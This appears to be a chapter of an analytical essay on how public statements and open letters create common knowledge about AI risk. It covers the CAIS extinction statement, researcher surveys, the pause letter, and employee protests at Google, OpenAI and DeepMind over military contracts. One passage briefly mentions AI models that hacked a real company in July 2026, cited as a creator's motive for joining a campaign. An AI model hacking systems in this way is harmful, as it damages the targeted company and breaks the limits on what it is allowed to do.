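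In a 1992 article, the political scientist Emanuel Adler called Pugwash a kind of "switchboard" through which experts made and kept up connections. This describes how the organisation could have had influence, but does not show that anyone acted on what they heard through it. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, a study of Pugwash in the Soviet Union, makes a stronger case for influence because it follows ideas to people who could use them. According to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018), the book traces how ideas crossed the Iron Curtain and how power worked inside the Soviet system. It highlights Pugwash's part in preparing the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

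Sceptics have argued that Western scientists who campaigned for arms control unwittingly served Soviet foreign policy. Kraft and colleagues think that Soviet attempts to influence such debates are well documented but that their effect on policy is far from clear. Western governments could still have learned something about Soviet positions through a channel that Moscow tried to exploit, though they would have had to allow for what Moscow wanted them to believe.

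Other evidence of Pugwash's influence is weaker than it looks. Henry Kissinger and Mikhail Gorbachev both acknowledged its work, and it shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat. This shows that powerful people valued Pugwash, but politicians can praise scientists for many reasons. Participants wrote much of the early history, and many of the government records that could settle whether Pugwash affected policy are still classified. Kraft and colleagues conclude that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may also have influenced policy directly.

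The best evidence that the 1955 statements had an effect is the Pugwash conference that followed. The Max Planck Society notes that Hahn's hope of bringing leaders to the negotiating table was not fulfilled and that the arms race expanded. The leaders of the four victorious powers met in Geneva a week after the Lindau meeting, but they could hardly have arranged the summit in that time.

### Using the precedent again

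On 5 July 2024, 30 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry signed a new Mainau declaration on the last day of the Lindau meeting, according to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *30 Nobel Laureates Sign Appeal Against Nuclear War* (2024). They warned of a significant probability that someone would use nuclear weapons, by accident or on purpose. According to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Mainau Declaration 2024 on Nuclear Weapons* (2024), the physicist David Gross said they wanted to alert the public and its leaders.

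The laureates reused the name, the occasion and the rule that signers must have a Nobel Prize. This makes a new statement easier to organise, since the meeting brings possible signers together and they already know what kind of text to expect. In Schelling's terms, the 1955 declaration has become a focal point. *Nobel Laureates' Call for Peace*, published by the German scientific society GDNÄ, describes another appeal, with 138 signatories, that builds on the declaration and addresses business leaders as well as governments.

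Hahn chose laureates partly to avoid suspicion in a divided country, and Russell looked for people whose agreement would surprise readers. Choosing signers by their prizes can produce an eminent list, but it does not ensure that they come from opposing sides. The 2024 declaration has more first signers than either 1955 text, but readers would have to look up the names to find out whether it shows any agreement between rivals.

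## Expert statements on AI extinction risk since 2023

The best-known public statement on AI risk is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Hundreds of researchers, executives and public figures signed it, agreeing that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the preamble, the organisers wrote that people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. They wanted "to create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who took those risks seriously.

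Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told *The New York Times* that even people who worked in AI wrongly believed that only a handful of them were worried, when many expressed concern in private. If he was right, worried researchers were in much the same position as Ana and her colleagues before the consultant's meeting. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, had kept quiet for a different reason. He told the same newspaper that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had left Google.

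### A sentence many people could sign

The organisers left out any policy demand, so a researcher who wanted to halt AI development could sign next to one who only wanted more safety work. They published only the names of people above a certain standing, because they thought this would give the statement more authority and make it more useful for coordination. Two months earlier, a potential signer of an open letter calling for a pause in AI development had wondered what readers would make of a tea brewer's name on the list. An AI researcher can't learn from a tea brewer's signature whether her colleagues are worried, and thousands of such names would make the informative ones harder to find.

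According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers verified signatures by email or personal contact. This mattered because the pause letter's organisers had not checked names properly at first, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun had to announce that he had not signed it. Checking names for the extinction statement took time, so new ones appeared slowly while it was getting the most attention.

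The published list labels each signer as an AI scientist or another notable figure, which helps researchers pick out their peers. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are listed first, followed by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Like Russell's 1955 list, it includes people from rival countries, among them professors at Chinese universities and the chief of research at the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence.

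The most conspicuous absence was Meta, and the press release itself pointed out that the company's leaders had not signed. LeCun, who worked there, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that he was the only one of the three who had not signed. Readers therefore learned that many leading experts were worried but some disagreed.

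### What researchers expected of each other

A survey from the year before the statement allows a rough check of Hendrycks's claim. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers in natural language processing, the field behind today's chatbots, to give their own views and predict how many colleagues would agree with each view. The results cover 327 people who had each co-authored at least two recent papers in the field's main venues. They made up about 5 percent of those who qualified, and Americans and Twitter users were probably overrepresented.

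The researchers misjudged each other badly on some subjects. On average they predicted that 47 percent would agree that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 percent did. They expected 53 percent to want more ideas from neighbouring disciplines, but 82 percent did.

Respondents were much better at predicting each other's views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey left them to define for themselves. Of those surveyed, 58 percent said that understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for the field, and 57 percent thought that recent work was a significant step towards it. The predictions were close to these figures. Some of this accuracy may be luck, because people who have no idea what others think tend to guess near 50 percent, and the true figures were close to that.

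On the question closest to the 2023 statement, 36 percent of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some of the others said they would have agreed with a less extreme comparison, so the share with serious worries was probably higher. Michael and colleagues point out large prediction errors on many other questions, but not on this one.

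The 36 percent of researchers who were worried were far more than a handful but still a minority, so a researcher who believed that most of her colleagues did not share this worry was right. The survey therefore shows no pluralistic ignorance about catastrophic risk.

A weaker version of Hendrycks's claim could still be true. Worried researchers may have known they were in a minority but greatly underestimated its size. Suppose a worried researcher has nine colleagues whose views are independent. If she believes 5 percent of the field shares her worry, she thinks there is a 63 percent chance that none of the nine does. If she learns that the figure is 36 percent, the chance falls to 2 percent, and she has much less reason to fear that raising the subject with them will make her look odd.

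The average prediction can also be accurate when many individual predictions are wrong. Forty-one percent of respondents thought that governments should regulate the field, and the average prediction was close to this, but 31 percent predicted support of 20 percent or less. If as many people made the same mistake about catastrophic risk, nearly a third of the field could have believed that hardly anyone was worried. Respondents who felt completely confident in their predictions were off by 20.9 percentage points on average, a little more than those who felt only slightly confident.

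Larger surveys since then have focused on what researchers think, and much less on what they believe their colleagues think. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. This confirms that concern was widespread, but it can't show whether the statement had changed anyone's beliefs about their colleagues. Measuring that would have required asking the same people the prediction questions before and after May 2023.

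Common knowledge could have been useful even if nobody had misjudged anything, as it was for Ana and her colleagues. Michael and colleagues noticed that their survey could help in this way. Researchers already knew that AGI was controversial, and once the results were out, they could also know that their colleagues knew it.

### Statements that ask for more

Four other campaigns made more specific demands. The counts in the table are from different dates, and some have probably grown since.

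| Text | Demand | Signatures | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 33,000 | Did not sign |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | None, beyond making extinction risk a global priority | Hundreds | All signed |
| Call for AI red lines, September 2025 | An international agreement on limits by the end of 2026 | More than 200 prominent people at launch | Did not sign |
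| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | No superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Almost 65,000 soon after launch | Did not sign |
| Team Human, autumn 2026 | A global slowdown through international agreements | No total at launch | Not the intended signers |

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, organised both the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence. Bengio, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, all signed the pause letter, which Gizmodo reports had more than 33,000 signatures. The signers wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every important developer, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly.

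Nobel laureates, former heads of state and others signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, but the chief executives of the leading AI companies again did not. The call gives examples of possible limits, such as never letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons, but the campaign did not endorse any particular limit and left the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The deadline it set for governments, the end of 2026, is more definite than its content, so anyone can check whether they have met it.

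The organisers of the Statement on Superintelligence used almost the same phrase about common knowledge as the Center for AI Safety had, but they sought a much wider range of signatories. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon alongside Hinton. More than 15,000 people had signed by the evening of the first day, according to the Future of Life Institute, which later reported almost 65,000 signatures. Particle News reported that no top executive of a major AI company signed, although one OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, did.

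The heads of the three companies signed only the text that contained no specific demands on them. One would expect this if their signatures committed them to nothing, but they could also have had honest objections to each of the demands in the other texts. For example, the pause letter did not name a safety standard that would end the pause, and someone who takes extinction seriously can still think that a six-month pause would achieve nothing. Positions have also changed since then. By October 2026, the organisers of Team Human wrote that the heads of the four leading AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown.

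Team Human asks the general public to sign. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) introduced it as a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down. Its headline number is the more than 300 million combined subscribers of the video creators who lead it. That total counts many viewers several times, and subscribing to a creator's channel does not mean supporting the movement. More than a quarter of the total comes from the engineer Mark Rober, whose channel has 83 million subscribers.

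The creators signed for different reasons. On Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, one creator mentions AI models that hacked a real company in July 2026, another mentions the environment, and a third mentions misinformation. As with the marches, welcoming all these concerns makes the total number of signatures larger but less informative. The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the names to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels, and the form asks for a postal code so that American signatures can reach the right representative. A local count is more useful to a politician than a worldwide total because it shows how many of her own voters signed.

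A representative poll would be better still for measuring opinion, because a statement's signatories are self-selected. The Future of Life Institute released a poll with its superintelligence statement, and Particle News reports that 64 percent of Americans favoured waiting until superintelligence is provably safe and controllable. But a poll doesn't give a worried voter a list of people she might recognise and join.

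### Authority and persuasion

The same signatures may have mainly persuaded people who had never thought about the subject and reasonably trusted experts. The extinction statement contains no argument, so any persuasive power has to come from its signatories. The press release stresses their credentials, including three Turing Awards, authorship of standard textbooks and citation counts. Journalists and politicians might need this information, since they are less likely than fellow researchers to know already that Hinton is eminent.

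Politicians responded to the experts' authority. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the whole statement in her annual address to the European Parliament to explain why governments should act. She introduced it as a warning from leading developers, academics and experts. The number of signatories may have made her more willing to raise the subject, but she treated the statement as evidence about AI and not as news about what researchers thought of each other.

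Interviews with signers of the pause letter also suggest that many wanted to raise an alarm. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed early signers for *Why They're Worried* (2023). Few expected the companies to pause, and relatively few were mainly worried about human extinction. More were concerned about how fast companies were competing to release new systems. The signers were therefore trying to influence public debate more than to arrange a joint pause. The public list of names was also a poor guide to their beliefs, because a reader who took each signature as a sign of fear about extinction would have been wrong about many of them.

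In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants who were shown headlines about catastrophic risks from AI became more concerned about such risks, although they read the headlines alone and did not learn how other participants had reacted. The headlines therefore persuaded people without publicity in Chwe's sense. The experiments did not test lists of signatures, though, and changing someone's survey answers is much easier than changing their behavior.

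The use of video creators fits this explanation too, because the first step in persuading people is to reach those who have not yet heard the argument. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with a popular creator drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. But viewers can also see the view count, much as people watching the Super Bowl know that millions of others are watching, so these numbers do not clearly favor either explanation.

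The list could be useful in the way Hendrycks intended, by showing people who were already worried that others were too. One such reader of the extinction statement was heartened to find the philosopher David Chalmers, the environmental writer Bill McKibben and the Taiwanese minister Audrey Tang on it, because none of them had been especially vocal about the risk. A few reactions like this do not show how common the experience was, or whether anyone who felt less alone acted on the concern.

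There is better evidence that the statements affected outsiders than that they affected researchers, partly because politicians' speeches are public and nobody recorded researchers' informal conversations.

### Distraction from present harms

Within days of the pause letter, the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two of their co-authors objected that its focus on hypothetical dangers ignored harms that AI companies were already causing, including exploitation of workers and concentration of power. The objection applies more strongly to the extinction statement, which, unlike the pause letter, doesn't mention propaganda or job losses.

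In a direct test, Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe did not make people less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants remained much more worried about these harms than about existential risks. This finding is a good reply to the claim that ordinary people can only worry about one kind of risk at a time. In the press release, Hendrycks had also called for action on both kinds.

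The experiments measured the opinions of people who read headlines, so they are a weaker reply to the claim that extinction warnings distract politicians. A parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings and can devote them to extinction even if its members stay just as concerned about bias. The objection can also be made about the signers, since a professor whose research contributes to present harms can sign a warning about the distant future and then carry on as before. The experiments do not address either possibility.

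### The companies' interests

Musk signed the pause letter after incorporating a new AI company on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the letter was published. A pause would have held back the competitors he was trying to catch. Others suspected that the established companies wanted regulation to protect their lead. In June 2023 *The Telegraph* argued that large firms can manage the cost of heavy regulation, while new entrants may not survive it.

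Most signers of the extinction statement, however, were academics, who had little to gain from barriers to entry. Meta was large enough to benefit from them, yet its leaders did not sign. This suggests that beliefs about the risk had some influence on who signed, although Meta also had commercial reasons to oppose restrictions.

The behaviour of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, only partly fits the charge of self-interest. DW notes that shortly before he signed, he had threatened to pull his company out of Europe over the EU's proposed AI law, then largely withdrew the threat. Someone who wanted heavy regulation as a barrier to competitors would not have been so quick to complain about it. But a company that wanted credit for responsibility without accepting legal limits might support a general warning and resist a specific law, as he did. The question of self-interest came up again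 in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international means of slowing AI. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

People who warn about AI while building it are not necessarily acting in bad faith. In the 2022 survey, 23 percent of researchers thought both that their field would do the world good and that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. If a reader still distrusts the executives and ignores their signatures, the extinction statement loses little of its scientific weight.

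### Vague wording

DW pointed out that the extinction statement did not explain what the risks were, how to reduce them or who should do it. The statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war is also ambiguous. It did not reassure one sympathetic reader, because governments were neglecting those risks too.

The organisers could reply that the statement had to be vague to win agreement, and that the list had a limited purpose. If the aim is to show researchers how many of their colleagues take extinction seriously, including a policy would make the list harder to interpret, since a missing name might then mean that someone disliked the policy. The same reply does not work for the Statement on Superintelligence, because it makes a demand. Bloomberg described the signers as calling for a ban. Russell, who had signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense",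 as The Daily Beast reported, but a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

Both readings are reasonable, because the prohibition would end once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public accepted it. But nobody has specified how many scientists would have to agree or how to measure public support. A government that wanted to comply would have to settle both questions first, and two signatories might disagree about the answers.

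### Training after the pause letter

The Decoder concluded in 2025 that the pause letter had not affected the industry's pace. Google announced in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, its next large model. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not attribute this to the letter, which he criticised for lacking technical nuance.

Few of the signers whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had expected a pause, so the lack of one does not show that the letter failed to achieve what they wanted. Supporters hoped at the time that the letter would widen the range of opinions people could express about AI. It may have done so, and that may have made the extinction statement easier to sign, but ChatGPT's success and the release of GPT-4 were also drawing attention to AI in those months.

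The letter was an attempt to coordinate the companies, but a pause depended on a handful of developers, and the signers insisted that it include all of them. An executive at one leading company could see from the list that the heads of the others had not signed, and could assume that the others had noticed the same thing. The 33,000 signatures from elsewhere did little to change the developers' expectation that their rivals would not pause, and more of them would not have solved this problem. If anything, the letter made it more public that the main developers were not planning to pause.

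## Open letters by technology company employees

The leading AI companies depend on their own researchers and engineers, so they cannot ignore them as easily as they could ignore most of the 33,000 people who signed the pause letter. If one engineer objects to a contract, her employer can replace her, and her colleagues may never learn why she left. Replacing several hundred who object together is slow and expensive, and each of them is less likely to be singled out. Like Ana in the earlier example, an employee may therefore be willing to object only if enough others will.

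Suppose a contract will earn a company $50 million, and each engineer who quits over it costs the company $1 million in recruitment and delays. The company loses money by keeping the contract only if more than 50 engineers quit. If 600 people sign a letter against the contract, that threshold is one signer in 12. If 4,600 sign, it is about one in 90, so management has to worry even if very few signers seem ready to leave.

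An open letter shows colleagues and managers at the same time how many employees object, but the two groups may interpret the number differently. If 600 people sign at a company of 200,000, a nervous engineer may see 600 people who would share the risk with her, while an executive may see only 0.3 percent of the staff.

### Project Maven

The best-known success is the 2018 protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. By early April, more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018, *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*). Newser's *3K Google Workers Sign Letter to CEO Over Pentagon Work* (2018) put the signatories at just under 5 percent of the workforce. The letter asked Google to cancel the project and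 promise never to build warfare technology, but it did not threaten a strike or resignations.

Google at first defended the contract. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*, a spokesman said that most of the signatures dated from before the company had been able to explain its work. The protest kept growing, and Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* reports more than 4,600 signatures and at least 13 resignations. On 1 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract. A few days later the company published AI principles, including a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

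Only about one signer in 350 had resigned, so Google was probably reacting more to bad publicity or the fear of further departures than to the losses so far. Greene reportedly said that the backlash had been terrible for the company (Boing Boing, *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract*, 2018). The Washington Times (2018) reported that she also told staff Maven had always been an 18-month contract, which fits the dates of September 2017 to March 2019 given in Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The expiry date made it easier for Google to give way, since it could let the contract run out instead of breaking it. But it does not explain why a company that wanted more military work turned down a renewal.

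Google removed the pledge in February 2025, after six years and eight months, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. According to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026), the drone work had gone to Amazon and Microsoft. The protest thus changed what Google did for several years but did not stop the Pentagon from getting the technology.

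Other campaigns from the same year had mixed results. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes a one-day walkout by 20,000 Google employees and contractors over sexual harassment, which helped end forced arbitration for full-time staff. Letters at several companies against contracts with US immigration agencies did not succeed as clearly. Fifty researchers threatened to boycott all work with KAIST, a South Korean university, over a suspected autonomous weapons project, and KAIST soon stated that it would not work on such weapons. The specific threat may explain the quick response, but KAIST may also have conceded little if it had never planned to build them.

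### When almost everyone signs

Of these letters, the one at OpenAI was signed by the largest share of staff. The company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Three days later, hundreds of employees signed a letter saying they might resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and stepped down. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Altman was back within a week, most of the board left, and he still ran the company three years later.

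Signing this letter carried little of the usual risk. Microsoft had said it would hire OpenAI's staff, so a signer who carried out the threat would still have had a job, and L, the loss from a failed attempt, was small. The company also could not dismiss nine-tenths of its workforce. Once most employees had signed, not signing may have been riskier, because holdouts would stand out if Altman returned. Some late signatures are therefore weak evidence of what the signers wanted.

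The staff also had the support of Microsoft and other investors, who wanted Altman back. Employees were waiting for a share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put it in doubt. The letter is good evidence that a board cannot easily resist a credible threat of mass resignation, but weaker evidence that employees can make a company more cautious, because their demand matched their own interests and those of investors.

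### A short list and a sit-in

In June 2024, 13 people signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Those four were well under 1 percent of the company's staff, and they made no threats.

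The signers asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that staff could already raise concerns at question sessions with the board and at leadership office hours, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. The company's clearest concession came before the letter, in May, when it released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements after press reports about the agreements.

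Platformer complained that the signers gave few details of what had gone wrong. The signers said that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking, which may explain the lack of detail. The letter was also limited as a participation signal. An OpenAI employee reading it would learn that four colleagues were worried enough to sign but thought it unsafe to be named. She would not learn who they were, so she could not approach them.

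Those four may have feared consequences like those that followed the protests over Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. In April 2024, employees occupied Google offices in New York and California and refused to leave until the company dropped the contract. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees within days and about 50 in all, by the organisers' count, out of a workforce of roughly 180,000. Google said that everyone it had dismissed had disrupted work, while the organisers said that some had only been bystanders.

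The following month about 200 people at Google DeepMind, around 5 percent of the unit, signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts. A similar share had signed against Maven, but this time Google kept the Nimbus contract. Besides the dismissals, the Nimbus dispute differed from Maven in that the contract ran for several years with no convenient expiry date. Employees also disagreed sharply about the war in Gaza, so the protesters could not count on the broad sympathy that the Maven letter had received.

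### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its AI models. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Employees of its rivals Google and OpenAI then published an open letter that made an argument similar to Chwe's. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, and that "that strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand". They asked the leaders of both companies to refuse together.

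People outside the companies organised the letter, which contained no threat. They verified each signer's job but let signers stay anonymous. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 160 people from Google and 40 from OpenAI had signed by the evening of 26 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported that the total soon passed 450, with about half of the signers named. By 10 March it was close to 900, still less than half of 1 percent of the two companies' combined workforce.

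The effort failed at OpenAI almost at once. Nolan reports that OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which showed other companies what could happen if they refused.

The letter assumed that each company would refuse if the other did, but they may have been in a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's quick agreement is consistent with that, but OpenAI might also have agreed because it expected Google to give in, even if it would have preferred a joint refusal. As with the pause letter, executives could not learn from the signatures what their rivals' leaders would do. Other suppliers, such as Elon Musk's xAI, were also willing to accept the Pentagon's terms.

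OpenAI made one partial retreat. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Altman later apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. By then customers were boycotting ChatGPT and at least one senior employee had resigned, so the open letter was only one of several pressures.

AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that on 27 April more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, published a letter asking Pichai to reject classified military work. Google signed a deal for such work at 4 p.m. the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The contract says that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for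 autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon.

The shares in the table are approximate, and the last column covers only changes that the protest could plausibly have caused.

| Protest | Share of staff | Threat | Employer's response | How long the result lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2018 | About 5% | None in the letter, but at least 13 resigned | Let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons | Pledge gone after 6 years 8 months |
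| OpenAI, 2023 | Over 90% | Mass resignation | Altman reinstated | Still in place |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | Under 1% | None | Pointed to existing channels | No clear result |
| Nimbus sit-ins, 2024 | Under 0.1% | Occupying offices | About 50 dismissals | No result |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Under 0.5% | None | Both companies signed deals | OpenAI reopened some terms |
| Letter to Pichai, 2026 | About 0.3% | None | Signed the same day | No result |

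Letters signed by a larger share of employees tended to get better results, but six cases chosen for their prominence are not enough to establish that the larger share was the cause. People are more willing to sign when they think a company is about to give in, and a company is more likely to give in when the demand is easy to meet.

The protests also influenced Pentagon officials, whom the signers had not addressed. More than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in March. The *New York Times* reported that this added to some Pentagon officials' doubts about relying on Google, because they remembered how it had dropped Maven. The Maven protest had thus made a later deal harder to reach by changing what the Pentagon expected of Google's staff.

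### Why Google's staff lost leverage

Belfield attributed the early victories to the AI community's shared culture and to the shortage of people with its skills. He defined bargaining power as the ability to impose losses on the other side while withstanding one's own. Estimates of the number of qualified people ranged from 22,400 to 300,000, and high salaries suggested a shortage. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said in 2019 that researchers should "vote with their feet" because there were too few of them to meet demand.

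Belfield also listed things that could weaken this position: a growing supply of graduates, non-disclosure agreements, the lack of unions and the politicisation of the subject. By 2026 current and former Google employees were telling Nolan that cost-cutting and layoffs had reduced their influence, and that managers hoped AI might replace some engineers. In the example of the $50 million contract, if losing each engineer cost the company half as much, twice as many would have to quit before it should give way.

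Belfield expected companies that sell to the public to be more sensitive to protest than those that depend on a few large clients, and this prediction has held up better. The boycott of ChatGPT came before Altman's promise to renegotiate, which fits the prediction, while Google's deal drew less attention and Google changed nothing.

A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google also responded to that protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Such closures remove places where employees can see what their colleagues have read and how they reacted, so shared or common knowledge turns back into private knowledge, even if nobody's opinion of a contract changes. A DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues had not heard of the 2026 letter, and that Google had never clearly told staff about the deal. If so, many of the 99.7 percent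 who did not sign had not decided against signing.

Employees still did some organising in the remaining channels. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, used a discussion channel to post a call to stand with Anthropic, and the post received more than 125 heart reactions. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes noting who had reacted and approaching them privately about a petition to Dean, which about 250 people signed within a day or two. Reacting with a heart was much less risky than signing a petition, so the reactions could reveal sympathisers who would not have come forward on their own.

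Turner thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary engineers quit, because AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. He therefore hoped to persuade Dean to tell Pichai that he could not stay if Google signed. Several senior employees indicated they would take the same stand if Dean did, which was in effect a small conditional pledge. This made coordination much easier, since a handful of people can talk to each other directly, but it left the whole plan dependent on Dean.

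No public evidence suggests that Dean made such a threat, though he may have argued against the deal in private. He left Google in August 2026, and Turner notes that nothing public links his departure to the contract. The idea that a few star employees can stop a deal therefore remains untested. Turner describes a similar case at a conference on AI ethics in Paris, where nearly everyone in the hall raised a hand for a statement supporting Anthropic. Everyone could see the result, but the decision was up to the association's leaders, who never held the members' poll they had announced.

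Signing predicted action in some cases. Turner and Sofia Liguori, an engineer at DeepMind in London, both signed the April letter and then resigned. Liguori had told Bloomberg that management's main answer was to ask staff to trust it, The Next Web reported. After the deal became public, she used sick leave and holiday to stop working, and she resigned in October, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). At the Maven rate of one resignation per 350 signers, 600 signatures would have produced about two resignations.

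Google has also turned down military work without a large public protest. In February 2026, it left a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. Employees may have influenced the review, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

In May 2026 DeepMind employees in Britain sought union representation, which would be more lasting than a letter. Two unions asked Google to recognise them as representatives of about 1,000 staff. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that 98 percent backed the bid in a vote among members of one of the unions, the CWU. Google replied that there had been no vote among its employees generally. The CWU result is a poor guide to what other staff think, because union members tend to favour unionising.

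The employees wanted Google to restore its weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. The campaign also planned "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini. Unlike letter-writers, a union would not have to start over with each new contract. In 2018, two Google employees circulating a letter against a censored search engine for China had complained that fighting one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

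### Legal protection

US law gives employees a reason to join with others before they complain. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects "concerted activities" for mutual aid or protection, whether or not the employees have a union, but it generally does not protect an engineer who speaks only for herself.

The Act has large gaps for people who sign such letters. It excludes supervisors, probably including many of the directors and vice presidents who signed the April letter. It covers protests about pay and conditions much more clearly than protests about how customers use a product, and it does not usually protect people who occupy their employer's offices. Some of the employees Google dismissed over Nimbus complained to the National Labor Relations Board anyway. Even a successful complaint can take years, so the prospect of one offers little reassurance to employees deciding whether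 to sign.

Most whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but the Right to Warn signers pointed out that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly addresses this. It protects employees of frontier AI developers who are responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken another law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

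Under SB 53, such a report may go to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. An open letter also reaches other readers. The law therefore makes it safer to tell an official about a danger, but does much less for an employee who wants her colleagues to know that she is worried, which is the kind of knowledge they need to act together.

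### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three published an open letter to the company's safety committees and advisers, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

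OpenAI responded the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company did not say publicly what they had shared.

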